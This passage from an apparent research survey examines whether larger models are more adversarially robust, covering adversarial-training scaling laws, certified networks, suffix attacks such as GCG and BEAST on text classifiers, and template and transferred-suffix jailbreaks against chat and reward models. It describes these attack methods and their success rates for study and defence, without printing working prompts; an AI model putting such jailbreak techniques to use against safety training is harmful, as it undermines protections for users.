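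With a bigger budget, a bigger network did improve robustness. The largest run trained the 366-million-parameter WideResNet-94-16, which led the leaderboard in April 2026, on 500 million images, counting repeats. It used roughly seven times as much compute as the run for the 79-million-parameter network and reached 73.71% robust accuracy, a gain of about two points. Clean accuracy rose from 93.11% to 93.68%, and the share of correct answers broken by the attack fell from 23.1% to 21.3%. Most of the gain in robust accuracy therefore came from greater resistance to attack. The gain corresponds to a power-law exponent of about 0.015 in compute, not far from the 0.01 that Debenedetti and colleagues found.

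### The plateau near 90%

To convert predicted losses into accuracies, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their own runs:

$$\text{robust accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\,L.$$

With perfect images and unlimited parameters and data, the loss falls to 0.48 and robust accuracy levels off at 89.8%. With the best images they had, the loss stops at 0.56 and accuracy at about 84%. Reaching 90% would therefore require a better image generator, however much compute is available. (These accuracies are under a 40-step PGD attack and run about one point higher than under AutoAttack.)

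Even with perfect images, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best GPUs of the time. The figure is so large because, in their formula, ten times the compute removes only about a quarter of the loss above the floor, even when the budget is divided in the best way. Halving the distance to the plateau therefore takes about 370 times as much compute. This also makes the estimate fragile, since it would be about 370 times smaller if the target accuracy were two points below the plateau instead of one.

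The fit used runs spanning about three orders of magnitude of compute, and 10³⁰ FLOPs is more than nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest of them. A prediction that far out depends heavily on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues tried three: a pure power law in compute, the formula above, and a variant in which poor images limit how much extra data can help. The table applies their conversion line to all three predictions. The third column is for 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 7,000 times the compute of the 73.71% run.

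| Formula | Images | Robust accuracy at 10²⁵ FLOPs | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | FID 1.76 | 88% | none |
| Main formula | FID 1.76 | 80% | 84% |
| Variant | FID 1.76 | 79% | 85% |
| Main formula | perfect | 86% | 90% |
| Variant | perfect | 84% | 87% |

At 10²⁵ FLOPs, the pure power law is already above the plateau that the other two formulas predict for the same images. The plateau exists partly because those two formulas include a constant term, and its height differs between them. The 10³⁰ figure suggests that scaling the 2024 method won't reach human performance with any realistic amount of compute, but it isn't a usable estimate of how much compute that would take.

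### Attacked images that people mislabel

Bartoldson and colleagues also investigated why robust accuracy might level off below 100%. Three members of their team and OpenAI's GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the team's best network got wrong, and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then classified the unaltered versions.

On average, the team members classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 classified 44% correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four answered correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, meaning they no longer matched their labels. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had turned the picture into a convincing example of another class. The rest were too unclear to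 recognise. The weaker attack used in training can also produce invalid images. It turned one horse into something that could pass for a dog, and adversarial training would then teach the network to call that image a horse.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau, by assuming that people would get all of the other 7,371 images right. Nobody checked that assumption, and the estimate would fall to 89% if people got 98% of those images right. Some of the human errors also had nothing to do with the attack. People misclassified between 11% and 15% of the 2,629 images even before the attack, depending on how one reads the reported 25% drop in accuracy between clean and attacked images. These errors account for three or four of the roughly 9.5 points of human error.

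The attack was also aimed at the network and only transferred to people, so 90.46% is not a robust accuracy in the usual sense. An attack designed to fool people might do more damage. Attacking a different network would produce different images, and Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robustly trained networks fooled people more often than attacks on ordinary ones. The test shows convincingly that invalid images exist at a budget of 8/255, but it had only three participants, all from the research team. The true share of invalid images could easily differ by several points, and the close match with the plateau may be luck.

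Later observations support the weaker conclusion. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that a lecture audience, shown two attacked images and a short list of classes, picked the model's wrong answers. In the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers recognised more than 80% of the time that images perturbed by 8/255 had been altered. This shows that perturbations of this size are perceptible, though not that they lead people to mislabel the image.

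Invalid images explain only part of the remaining gap. Without the 727, the best network's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, still 17 points below the human estimate of 96.46% on the same images. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) suggests a geometric reason. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the set of all inputs assigned to a class with more than 90% confidence extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, whereas real photographs of one class vary in only about 20. A set that fills almost the whole space passes close to every image, so a small perturbation can reach it. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was lower where these sets had more dimensions, and even the most robust networks' sets had far more than real photographs do. This correlation doesn't show whether making networks larger would reduce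 the number of dimensions.

### Scaling fits on other models

Later work has tested scaling in different settings. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* fitted logarithmic trends to 36 published vision models under black-box attacks, which doesn't test how best to spend an adversarial-training budget. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) comes closer, with a preregistered study of text classifiers built from Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. It measured how much compute adversarial training needed to bring the success rate of a 128-iteration gradient-guided attack below 10% on a spam-detection task.

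The required compute grew as N^0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large needed about four times as much compute to defend. Pretraining compute grew faster, so defence compute fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* counts this as a case where scaling helps, which is true for someone who needs the large model anyway. But someone who only wants a robust spam filter would use less compute by defending the smallest model that filters spam well enough. For film reviews the exponent was 0.35, with a wider interval. When training used a weaker attack that tries random tokens, no model reached the target.

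Better training methods also shift the scaling curve, so a scaling law fitted to an older method can't be used to predict the gains from a new one. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) gave classifiers access to an image generator's internal representations, as well as its images, during adversarial training. This consistently improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

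### Data and size in provably smooth networks

Certified accuracy, which doesn't depend on the strength of an attack, offers another test of scaling. Much of this work uses 1-Lipschitz networks, which cannot increase the distance between two inputs. Designers usually ensure this by building every layer with the same property (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026). One forward pass then gives a certified radius in the ℓ2 norm, equal to the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2. Certifying a prediction at a common budget of 36/255, or about 0.14, therefore requires a gap of at least 0.2. A perturbation that changes every colour value by 8/255 is about twelve times as long as that budget, so the certified accuracies below are not comparable with the AutoAttack figures above.

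Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained such networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, making more passes over the smaller subsets to keep training compute constant. Each doubling of the data added about five points of certified accuracy. Spending more compute on the same data helped much less, and the benefit levelled off. The networks could fit the 50,000 training images almost perfectly even under perturbation, so their size wasn't the limit at this stage.

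Network size began to matter once Prach and Lampert added up to a million generated images. For a network of fixed size, the gains from more data eventually shrank, although they note that the quality of the generated images may be partly responsible. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) similarly found little difference between 5 million and 10 million generated images. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023), Hu, Leino and colleagues reached 78.1% certified accuracy with a million carefully filtered images, the best result for a 1-Lipschitz network at the time. They had also added large dense layers to increase the network's capacity.

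Prach and Lampert also prove that in some problems no amount of capacity can replace data. In their example, each input is a list of numbers. The last number is tiny, and its sign gives the label. The others are each +1 or −1, and their combination also determines the label, through an arbitrary table with one entry per combination. An ordinary classifier only has to read the last number, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier has to learn the table. With 23 numbers per input, the table has over four million entries, and 50,000 training examples cover at most about 1% of them. Averaged over all such tables, the robust accuracy of any learning algorithm is then below 51%. CIFAR-10 has a milder version of this problem. An ordinary network reached about 85% accuracy using only directions that hold 2% of the variation in the images, and a robust classifier can't rely on so little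 variation.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built 1-Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters. Their CIFAR-10 results show how the effects of network size and data depend on each other.

| Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
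| 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

On the original images alone, the network with four times as many parameters did better at the smallest budget but worse at the other two. With generated images, doubling the size improved results at all three budgets. But clean accuracy rose faster than certified accuracy, so the larger network had certificates for a smaller share of its correct answers (88% instead of 90% at the smallest budget).

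On 400 classes of ImageNet, with a budget of 1, the gains from width were steadier. Each doubling of the parameter count from 64 million to one billion added 1.6 to 2.0 points, raising certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Almost all of this gain came from higher clean accuracy, which rose from 40.5% to 51.7%, while the share of correct answers that were certified rose only from 57% to 58%. Extra depth stopped helping at 64 layers.

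## Text classifiers from millions to billions of parameters

Almost all the evidence so far comes from image classifiers. Language models allow a wider comparison of sizes because developers release them in families of similar design, and researchers can turn each model into a classifier by replacing its output layer. Howe and colleagues made classifiers this way from Pythia models of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, about a 1,500-fold range, and from Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 billion to 14 billion.

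Pythia isolates the effect of size better than Qwen2.5 does, because every Pythia model was trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Qwen2.5's training data is not public, and Howe and colleagues estimate that its smallest model was trained on more text than the others. But Pythia's larger models also used more pretraining compute, since training a model with ten times the parameters on the same text takes ten times the compute.

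### Adding words without changing the label

The attacker in these experiments only adds 10 or 25 tokens to the message, usually at the end. The added words must not change the correct label. For example, an email about a failed download is still not spam when ten unrelated words follow it. In two of the six classification tasks, the label is guaranteed to stay the same because the instructions tell the classifier to ignore anything after the question. For the other four, Howe and colleagues checked a random sample by hand.

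With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token suffixes. Tokens are discrete, so the attacker can't adjust them gradually by following gradients, as PGD does with pixel values. The simplest of the three attacks tries random suffixes until one works. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) uses the classifier's gradients to shortlist replacements for single tokens, tests some of them and keeps the best. BEAST builds a suffix one token at a time without using gradients, keeping several promising versions at each step. Howe and colleagues ran GCG separately on each input, which makes it much stronger than a search for one suffix that works on many inputs.

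### Size without adversarial training

Howe and colleagues first fine-tuned every model on 20,000 ordinary examples per task, without attacks. The accuracies below are for the smallest and largest model in each family, and each is the lowest across that model's training runs.

| Task | Question | Pythia, clean accuracy | Qwen2.5, clean accuracy | GCG steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Is this email spam? | 98.0% → 99.0% | 99.5% → 99.5% | 10 |
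| IMDB | Is this film review positive? | 86.1% → 95.5% | 95.0% → 96.5% | 10 |
| PasswordMatch | Are these two passwords the same? | 99.5% → 99.5% | not tested | 10 |
| WordLength | Which of these two words is longer? | 87.6% → 96.0% | not tested | 2 |
| Helpful | In which conversation is the assistant more helpful? | 60.9% → 60.9% | 67.0% → 71.0% | 2 |
| Harmless | In which conversation is the assistant more harmless? | 59.4% → 68.8% | 66.8% → 71.0% | 2 |

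On IMDB, increasing model size made Pythia models much more robust. The GCG attack flipped almost all of the smallest model's correct answers but fewer than 20% of the largest one's, leaving the smallest with almost no robust accuracy and the largest with above 76%. Better clean accuracy explains very little of that difference.

On Spam, increasing the classifier from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made it easier to attack. On WordLength, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models did somewhat better on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam and not clearly on Helpful. The differences between sizes were also smaller than in Pythia, partly because the range of sizes was narrower. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's huge training set, much of it written by larger models, is another reason.

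The results for Helpful and Harmless are hard to interpret because the classifiers were barely better than chance. Suppose a classifier with 60.9% accuracy classifies some inputs reliably and guesses on the rest. It then classifies about 22% of inputs reliably, and nearly two thirds of its correct answers are lucky guesses. Counting only inputs that the model first got right therefore doesn't separate robustness from capability very well. On Harmless, the same calculation puts lucky guesses at 68% of correct answers for the smallest Pythia model and 45% for the largest. The larger model might look more robust only because fewer of its correct answers are guesses that an attacker can easily overturn.

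The attacks were also short. Howe and colleagues chose the number of steps for each task so that success rates wouldn't bunch up at 0% or 100%, which makes sense for comparing sizes. But after ten steps, or two, we learn how quickly a classifier fails and not whether a damaging suffix exists. When they let the attacks run longer, success rose smoothly with compute at every size, roughly following the line

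$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\,\log_{10}\kappa+b,$$

where ρ is the attack success rate and κ the attack compute, as a share of the model's pretraining compute. The slope a measures how much the attacker gains from extra compute. With a = 1, ten times the compute raises a success rate of 1% to about 9%, and a rate of 50% to about 91%. The slope usually fell as models grew, so attackers of larger models gained less from each increase. This too varied by task. Under GCG, size made almost no difference to the slope on PasswordMatch and WordLength, and under the random attack the slope rose with size on WordLength.

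Size improved robustness more consistently when the task was to refuse harmful questions rather than classify text. Howe and colleagues gave the chat versions of Qwen2.5 questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark, and each larger model was harder to attack than the one before. They think size helped more consistently here because these models, unlike the classifiers, had already been through safety training.

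### Fewer rounds, more compute

To test that idea, they trained the classifiers against attacks. In each round, they attacked 200 examples using the current model, added the results to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from ordinary data. They strengthened the attack during training, from 8 GCG steps to 64.

Five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

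Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training than smaller ones to become equally robust, but they needed more FLOPs because each round takes more compute on a larger model. With equal compute for adversarial training, the smaller classifier was more robust, even before counting the larger model's pretraining. Large models kept any initial advantage, but adversarial training didn't widen it, since all sizes improved at about the same rate.

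Howe and colleagues tested the trained models with up to 128 GCG steps, twice as many as in the longest training attack, but that may still be too few to reveal how vulnerable the models are. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) adversarially trained a retrieval model, which scores how well a passage matches a search query, and attacked it by making small random edits to irrelevant passages. A 128-step search moved 9% of those passages to the top of the ranking. A search with four times as many steps, and four times as many variants tried at each step, moved 78%. Their model and attack differed from those of Howe and colleagues, but success rates below 5% after 128 GCG steps could likewise rise a good deal under a longer attack.

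### How defence compute grows with size

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* reanalyzes these same training runs. It is the source of the 0.60 exponent for Spam mentioned earlier with the scaling laws for images. Its only author, Jeremy Canale, registered the protocol, analysis code and decision rule before examining any outcomes.

The reanalysis covers eight Pythia sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and counts the compute used for both training and finding attacks. A model counts as reaching the target of 10% attack success only if it still meets the target at the next check and its clean accuracy stays within two points of its starting value.

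Over this range of sizes, the fitted defence compute for Spam rises about 33-fold (12-fold to 95-fold across the exponent's 95% interval). The largest model needed about a twelfth as many training examples as the smallest, but each example took about 340 times as much compute. Pretraining compute also rose about 340-fold, so defence compute fell as a share of it. The other tasks had lower exponents, though the intervals overlap.

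| Task | Exponent | 95% interval | Extra defence compute for a model ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0 times |
| WordLength | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 3.1 times |
| PasswordMatch | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 2.5 times |
| IMDB | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 2.2 times |

The Spam exponent was fairly stable across other analysis choices. It stayed between 0.45 and 0.61 with a stricter or looser target, a weaker final attack or a different parameter count, and between 0.55 and 0.66 when any one model size was left out.

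A more serious problem is that the training recipe changed with model size. To keep total compute similar, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest models 60 rounds and the largest only five. Because the attack grew from 8 to 64 steps over the whole run, strong attacks came much later for small models. These models probably used more compute than necessary to reach the target, which would make the exponent too low. Only the four smallest models had the same number of rounds. Their exponent was 0.25, but its interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to reveal much about the size of the bias.

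The exponent also depends on the attack used in training. Training against random suffixes never reached the target, so no exponent could be fitted. GCG's lowest success rate was between 15% and 35%, depending on the task.

### When the attacker changes the attack

Larger models did have an advantage when the attacker inserted tokens in a slightly different place than in training. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models on Spam with attacks at the end of the email, then tested them with the tokens inserted 90% of the way through. The large models kept most of their robustness. Smaller ones improved more slowly as training went on, and some stopped improving.

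When the attacker put the tokens at the start, the training gave no reliable protection at any size. Howe and colleagues ran this test only once per model, because changing the first words of a text forces the model to recompute everything after them. Perhaps the classifiers had mainly learned to discount strange text near the end, and the larger ones applied this a little more broadly. Either way, a defender who doesn't know where the attack will appear can't rely on size to make up for missing training examples.

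Changing the search method mattered less. Training against GCG also protected models against BEAST, the weaker attack, and this protection carried over about equally well at every size. Training against random suffixes helped small models more than large ones, cutting GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%.

### Attack compute against defence compute

Howe and colleagues also asked whether attackers or defenders gain more when both spend more. They plotted the compute an attacker needs per input to reach a 2% success rate against the compute the defender spent on adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s means

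$$\text{attack compute}=c\times(\text{defence compute})^{s},$$

where c is a constant for each model size. If s were 1, doubling the defence compute would force the attacker to double theirs. Every slope they measured was below 1. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who spends four times as much only forces the attacker to spend twice as much. If both double their compute, the attack succeeds more often. The slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

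Even with a slope below 1, attacking can still take more compute in total than defending, because the defender trains the model once while the attacker has to search again for every input. At a 2% success rate, the attacker also needs about 50 inputs on average to get one through. That may be fine for a spammer with thousands of messages, but not for someone who needs one particular message to pass.

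Despite the slopes, Howe and colleagues think that defenders might eventually gain the advantage. The lines for larger models lie higher and further to the left, so the attacker needs more compute to overcome the same defence compute. As a rough estimate from the exponent of 0.60, a model ten times as large takes about four times as much compute to defend to the same standard, but each attack step takes about ten times as much. The ratio of attack compute to defence compute therefore rises about 2.5-fold. If this continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it.

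That prediction extends the trend well beyond the models Howe and colleagues tested. Much of the defender's advantage would come from model size, which increases the compute needed for each attack step without making damaging suffixes any rarer. The defender also needs more compute for every ordinary prediction with a larger model. Howe and colleagues note that more efficient ways of finding training attacks could improve the slopes for defenders, but attackers can also find more efficient methods.

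### Cheap attacks on chat models

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared low-compute and high-compute attacks on chat models by plotting the share of harmful requests that succeeded against the compute used. They call this plot a risk-compute curve. They tested Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 200 harmful requests, allowing ten attempts or search steps for each. The attacks included GCG and one that wrapped the request in ready-made templates, such as a role-play.

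| Parameters | GCG: compute to reach 50% success | GCG: success after ten steps | Templates: compute to reach 50% success | Templates: success after ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 TFLOPs | 99% | 8.2 TFLOPs | 99% |
| 3 billion | 174 TFLOPs | 81% | 13.4 TFLOPs | 98% |
| 7 billion | 400 TFLOPs | 73% | 22.8 TFLOPs | 94% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the compute needed for GCG, measured in TFLOPs (trillions of arithmetic operations), rose 20-fold. But the model also became about 15 times as large, so most of the increase may reflect more compute per step rather than greater resistance. GCG's success rate fell from 99% to 73% with the same number of steps, which is better evidence that the larger model was harder to fool. Size made hardly any difference against templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues found the same pattern on a second set of 100 requests.

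An attacker can also search for a suffix on a small model and use it on a larger one. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised suffixes on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and tried them on Qwen3-8B, a newer model with 8 billion parameters. The suffixes worked on 15% of the requests in the main set and 6% in the second. Those rates are low, but the search took no more compute than an attack on the small model. This weakens the argument that large models will require too much compute to attack.

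Training made a bigger difference than size in these tests. Ehghaghi and colleagues also attacked four versions of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, saved at successive stages of training. GCG succeeded on every request before the model was trained to follow instructions, on 31% after the first stage of that training, and on 54% after the last. The later stages undid some of the protection, although the number of parameters stayed the same.

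### Reward models of three sizes

Reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones, did not become steadily more robust with size. Tamber and colleagues tested three from the same series, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and, as far as they knew, no adversarial training. The attacker tried to make a worse answer score higher than a better one, using up to 512 edits. Small random edits succeeded 86% of the time against the smallest model, 57% against the middle one and 84% against the largest. With gradient-guided edits, the rates were 86%, 68% and 88%.

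Tamber and colleagues also inserted unrelated sentences into good answers. This raised the answer's score in 0.5% of cases for the smallest model, 0.6% for the middle one and 2.0% for the largest. The comparison used only 100 prompts, and the 8-billion-parameter model was built on an earlier release of Llama than the other two, so size was not the only difference.

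## Comparisons of published models of different sizes

Published models, like the three reward models, usually differ in more than size. Developers usually train larger models on more data and with newer methods, and often on higher-resolution images. But using published models lets researchers test a far wider range than they could afford to train.

### Thirty-six vision models

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, from September 2025, covers 36 vision models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Their training sets range from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The researchers tested each model on six kinds of altered or unusual image:

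- photographs with random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- photographs under a semi-transparent pattern of circles
- photographs under a semi-transparent pattern of nested polygons
- objects cut out of their photographs and placed on a black or noisy background
- ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions at five levels of severity
- ImageNet-R, which shows familiar objects as paintings, sketches, embroidery and so on

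They averaged the attack success rates across the six categories and fitted a line:

$$\text{success rate (\%)}=-13.39\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})+141.18.$$

The fitted line gives an attack success rate of 42.1% at 25 million parameters and 20.7% at a billion, a fall of 13.4 points per tenfold increase in size. The line reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters and then turns negative, so it can't hold far beyond the tested range. A similar fit for training data gives a fall of only 3.2 points per tenfold increase.

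The researchers call these changes black-box attacks, but none of them is a small perturbation optimised against the model under test. They apply the same kinds of change to every model, regardless of its weaknesses, and many of the changes are easy to see. The two mask categories also strongly affect the average, accounting for 59% of the improvement from the smallest to the largest model in the DINOv2 family of self-supervised models.

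### Size mixed with everything else

Across the 36 models, the correlation between model size and dataset size is 0.59. When the researchers fitted both together, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the success rate by 12.5 points and a tenfold increase in data lowered it by 0.5. Most of the 3.2-point effect of data therefore came from larger models being trained on larger datasets.

Data may matter more than the joint estimate suggests, because the largest datasets in the sample mostly come from the open web, with little curation. In separate fits for web-crawled and other datasets, without adjusting for model size, the attack success rate fell by about 4.4 points per tenfold increase in data. At equal amounts of data, the fitted rate was nearly seven points higher for web-crawled datasets. Two CLIP models (which match images with captions) allow a closer comparison, since they have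 almost the same architecture and both use data from the MetaCLIP project. The attack success rate was 24.3% for the model trained on about six times as many images and 27.1% for the other. That is a fall of about 3.5 points per tenfold increase in data, seven times the joint estimate.

We can also use the published scores to check the effect of size within a family. The table lists each model's average score across all six categories and compares the change in that average with the change the fitted line predicts.

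| Smaller → larger model | Parameters | Average success rate | Predicted fall | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S → DINOv2-G | 23 million → 1.14 billion | 32.6% → 10.3% | 22.7 | 22.3 |
| BEiT-B/16 → BEiT-L/16 | 86 million → 307 million | 28.6% → 21.0% | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| ViT-B/32 → ViT-L/32 | 88 million → 307 million | 40.8% → 39.7% | 7.2 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI CLIP B/32 → L/14 | 151 million → 428 million | 42.8% → 26.5% | 6.0 | 16.3 |

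The line predicts the first two changes almost exactly but is far off on the last two. The number after the slash in a model's name is the width in pixels of the patches it cuts the image into, and in the CLIP pair this changes along with model size. Patch size alone can make a large difference. ViT-L/16 and ViT-L/32 have the same number of parameters, training data and image resolution, but their success rates are 31.8% and 39.7%. ViT-L/16 processes 576 patches per image, compared with 144 for ViT-L/32, which takes roughly four times as much compute. If we compare models only by parameter count, we can easily attribute to parameters a gain that came from extra inference compute.

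Even the DINOv2 models didn't all have the same training. Meta trained the largest one directly and then trained the smaller ones to imitate it.

The parameter count is also ambiguous. For a CLIP model, it includes a text encoder that never processes the image. PaliGemma, the largest of the 36 models, combines an image encoder with a language model. Its success rate was about 32%, whereas the line predicts 14%.

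The researchers conclude that data quality, architecture and training objective matter more than raw scale. Their results support this for data quality and architecture. DINOv2-L and ViT-L/32 both have about 307 million parameters, but their success rates differ by 27 percentage points, as much as the line would predict for a hundredfold difference in size. The evidence on training objectives is weaker. The average success rate was 27.9% for contrastive models such as CLIP, 28.4% for self-supervised models and 34.3% for supervised ones, but the groups overlap so much that the researchers call the effect limited elsewhere in the paper.

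Training on similarly altered images made a bigger difference than model size. In a ten-class test with heavy polygon masks, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 26% of the images correctly. After three epochs of fine-tuning in which half the images had lighter masks of a related pattern, it classified 87% correctly, slightly more than DINOv2-B, which has more than three times as many parameters. Six people averaged 93%, so the objects were still recognisable under the masks. The fine-tuned network was less accurate when the masks had new colours.

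### Average damage and worst-case damage

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C and distinguished worst-case adversarial robustness from corruption robustness, which is average accuracy over changes that don't depend on the classifier.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, express both in terms of the error set E, which contains every input that the classifier gets wrong:

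$$\text{corruption robustness}=\Pr_{x\sim q}[x\notin E],\qquad \text{adversarial robustness}=\Pr_{x\sim p}[d(x,E)>\varepsilon].$$

Here p is the distribution of ordinary images, q is the distribution of corrupted images, and d(x, E) is the distance from an image x to the nearest misclassified image. Corruption robustness depends on how often images drawn from q are misclassified, while adversarial robustness depends on how close an ordinary image is to the nearest misclassified one.

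For a linear classifier and random Gaussian noise, there is an exact relation between the two:

$$d(x,E)=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each colour value, μ is the error rate on noisy copies of the image, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image when σ is 0.1. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the original in the ℓ2 norm, but the nearest error is 0.23 away.

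A larger model can handle noise much better and still be easy to attack. Suppose it cuts the error rate on noisy copies tenfold, to 0.1%. That would be an impressive gain on a corruption benchmark, but the distance to the nearest error would grow only from 0.23 to 0.31. To withstand every perturbation of length 0.5, a common ℓ2 budget, the classifier would have to fail on fewer than about three noisy copies in ten million.

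Ford and colleagues found that most of the images they tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models came close to this relation, even though neural networks aren't linear. The gap also grows with the number of pixels. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that when decision boundaries are flat enough, a classifier tolerates random noise about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation, where d is the number of input values. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that factor is about 388.

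Ford and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion from the same relation. They regard errors on noisy images and adversarial examples as two signs of one problem, and expect progress on either to help with the other. The formula predicts only a very small gain in adversarial robustness for each improvement in noise accuracy. It also covers only Gaussian noise, so it can't be used to predict how a gain on masks or paintings would affect adversarial robustness.

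### Large encoders with no defence

The four DINOv2 models allow a direct comparison, because *Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025) reports white-box PGD attacks on models of the same four sizes. The attacks ran for 30 steps with a budget of 8/255 and kept the typical change to a colour value below about 2.6/255. The second column repeats the averages from the 36-model study, and the other two show ImageNet accuracy.

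| Model | Success rate of untargeted changes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under white-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 32.6% | 80.0% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2-B | 22.1% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2-L | 12.6% | 85.5% | 0.3% |
| DINOv2-G | 10.3% | 85.2% | 0.3% |

The largest model had fifty times as many parameters as the smallest and made about a third as many errors under the six general changes. Both performed very poorly against PGD, where the largest was only slightly better.

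Large CLIP models fail under even smaller perturbations. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (*Robustness in Both Domains*, 2025) tested ViT-L, ViT-H and ViT-g at a perturbation budget of 2/255, using the first two attacks from AutoAttack. Clean accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly with size, from 76.4% to 77.8%, but accuracy under attack was 0.0% for all three models.

A single model can also remain accurate when image style or quality changes, yet fail under adversarial attack. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that a ViT-L version of CLIP correctly classifies 89.1% of the paintings, sketches and other renditions in ImageNet-R, but none of them after a white-box attack at 4/255. In *Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025), DINOv2-S kept an accuracy of more than 94% when images were blurred, compressed or converted to greyscale, but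 PGD at 3/255 reduced it to zero.

By contrast, *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) reports that white-box PGD never succeeded more than 62% of the time against a synthetic-image detector built on DINOv2. The paper attributes this to the stability of DINOv2's internal features. But the accuracy of DINOv2 models under attack falls to zero on ImageNet, so the detector's two-way task or the attack's settings seem at least as likely to explain the result.

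### What would isolate size

A fair test would train several sizes of one architecture from scratch, on the same images and with the same recipe, patch size and resolution, then attack each model separately, adding attack steps until its accuracy stopped falling. The controlled experiments on adversarially trained image classifiers come much closer to this than comparisons of published models do, and they found modest gains in robustness that shrank at larger sizes.

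If every undefended model has zero accuracy at a perturbation budget of 2/255, the test can't show whether the larger models needed slightly bigger perturbations to fail. Measuring the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification for each image would reveal such a difference, although it might be too small to matter to a defender.

Fine-tuning published models against attacks doesn't remove the confounding. Abad Rocamora and colleagues fine-tuned their three CLIP encoders this way and measured robust accuracy at 2/255 of 47.6% for ViT-L, 48.4% for ViT-H and 41.8% for ViT-g. The largest model did worst, but they suggest this may be because they trained it with a smaller batch size. Wang, Xie and colleagues' best model scored 60.0% at 4/255, against 42.5% for the best earlier model they compared it with. Their model was larger, but it was also trained adversarially from the start,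 on a different and much larger dataset, and used higher-resolution images.

Attacks used to test robustness should also be built against the model with its defence in place. Pulfer and colleagues added a few trained tokens to the input of each DINOv2 model, but built the attacks without them, on the assumption that the defender keeps them secret. With the tokens, accuracy under attack rose to 31.9% for the smallest model and 63.1% for the largest. These results don't establish that larger models would be more robust against an attacker who knows the tokens.

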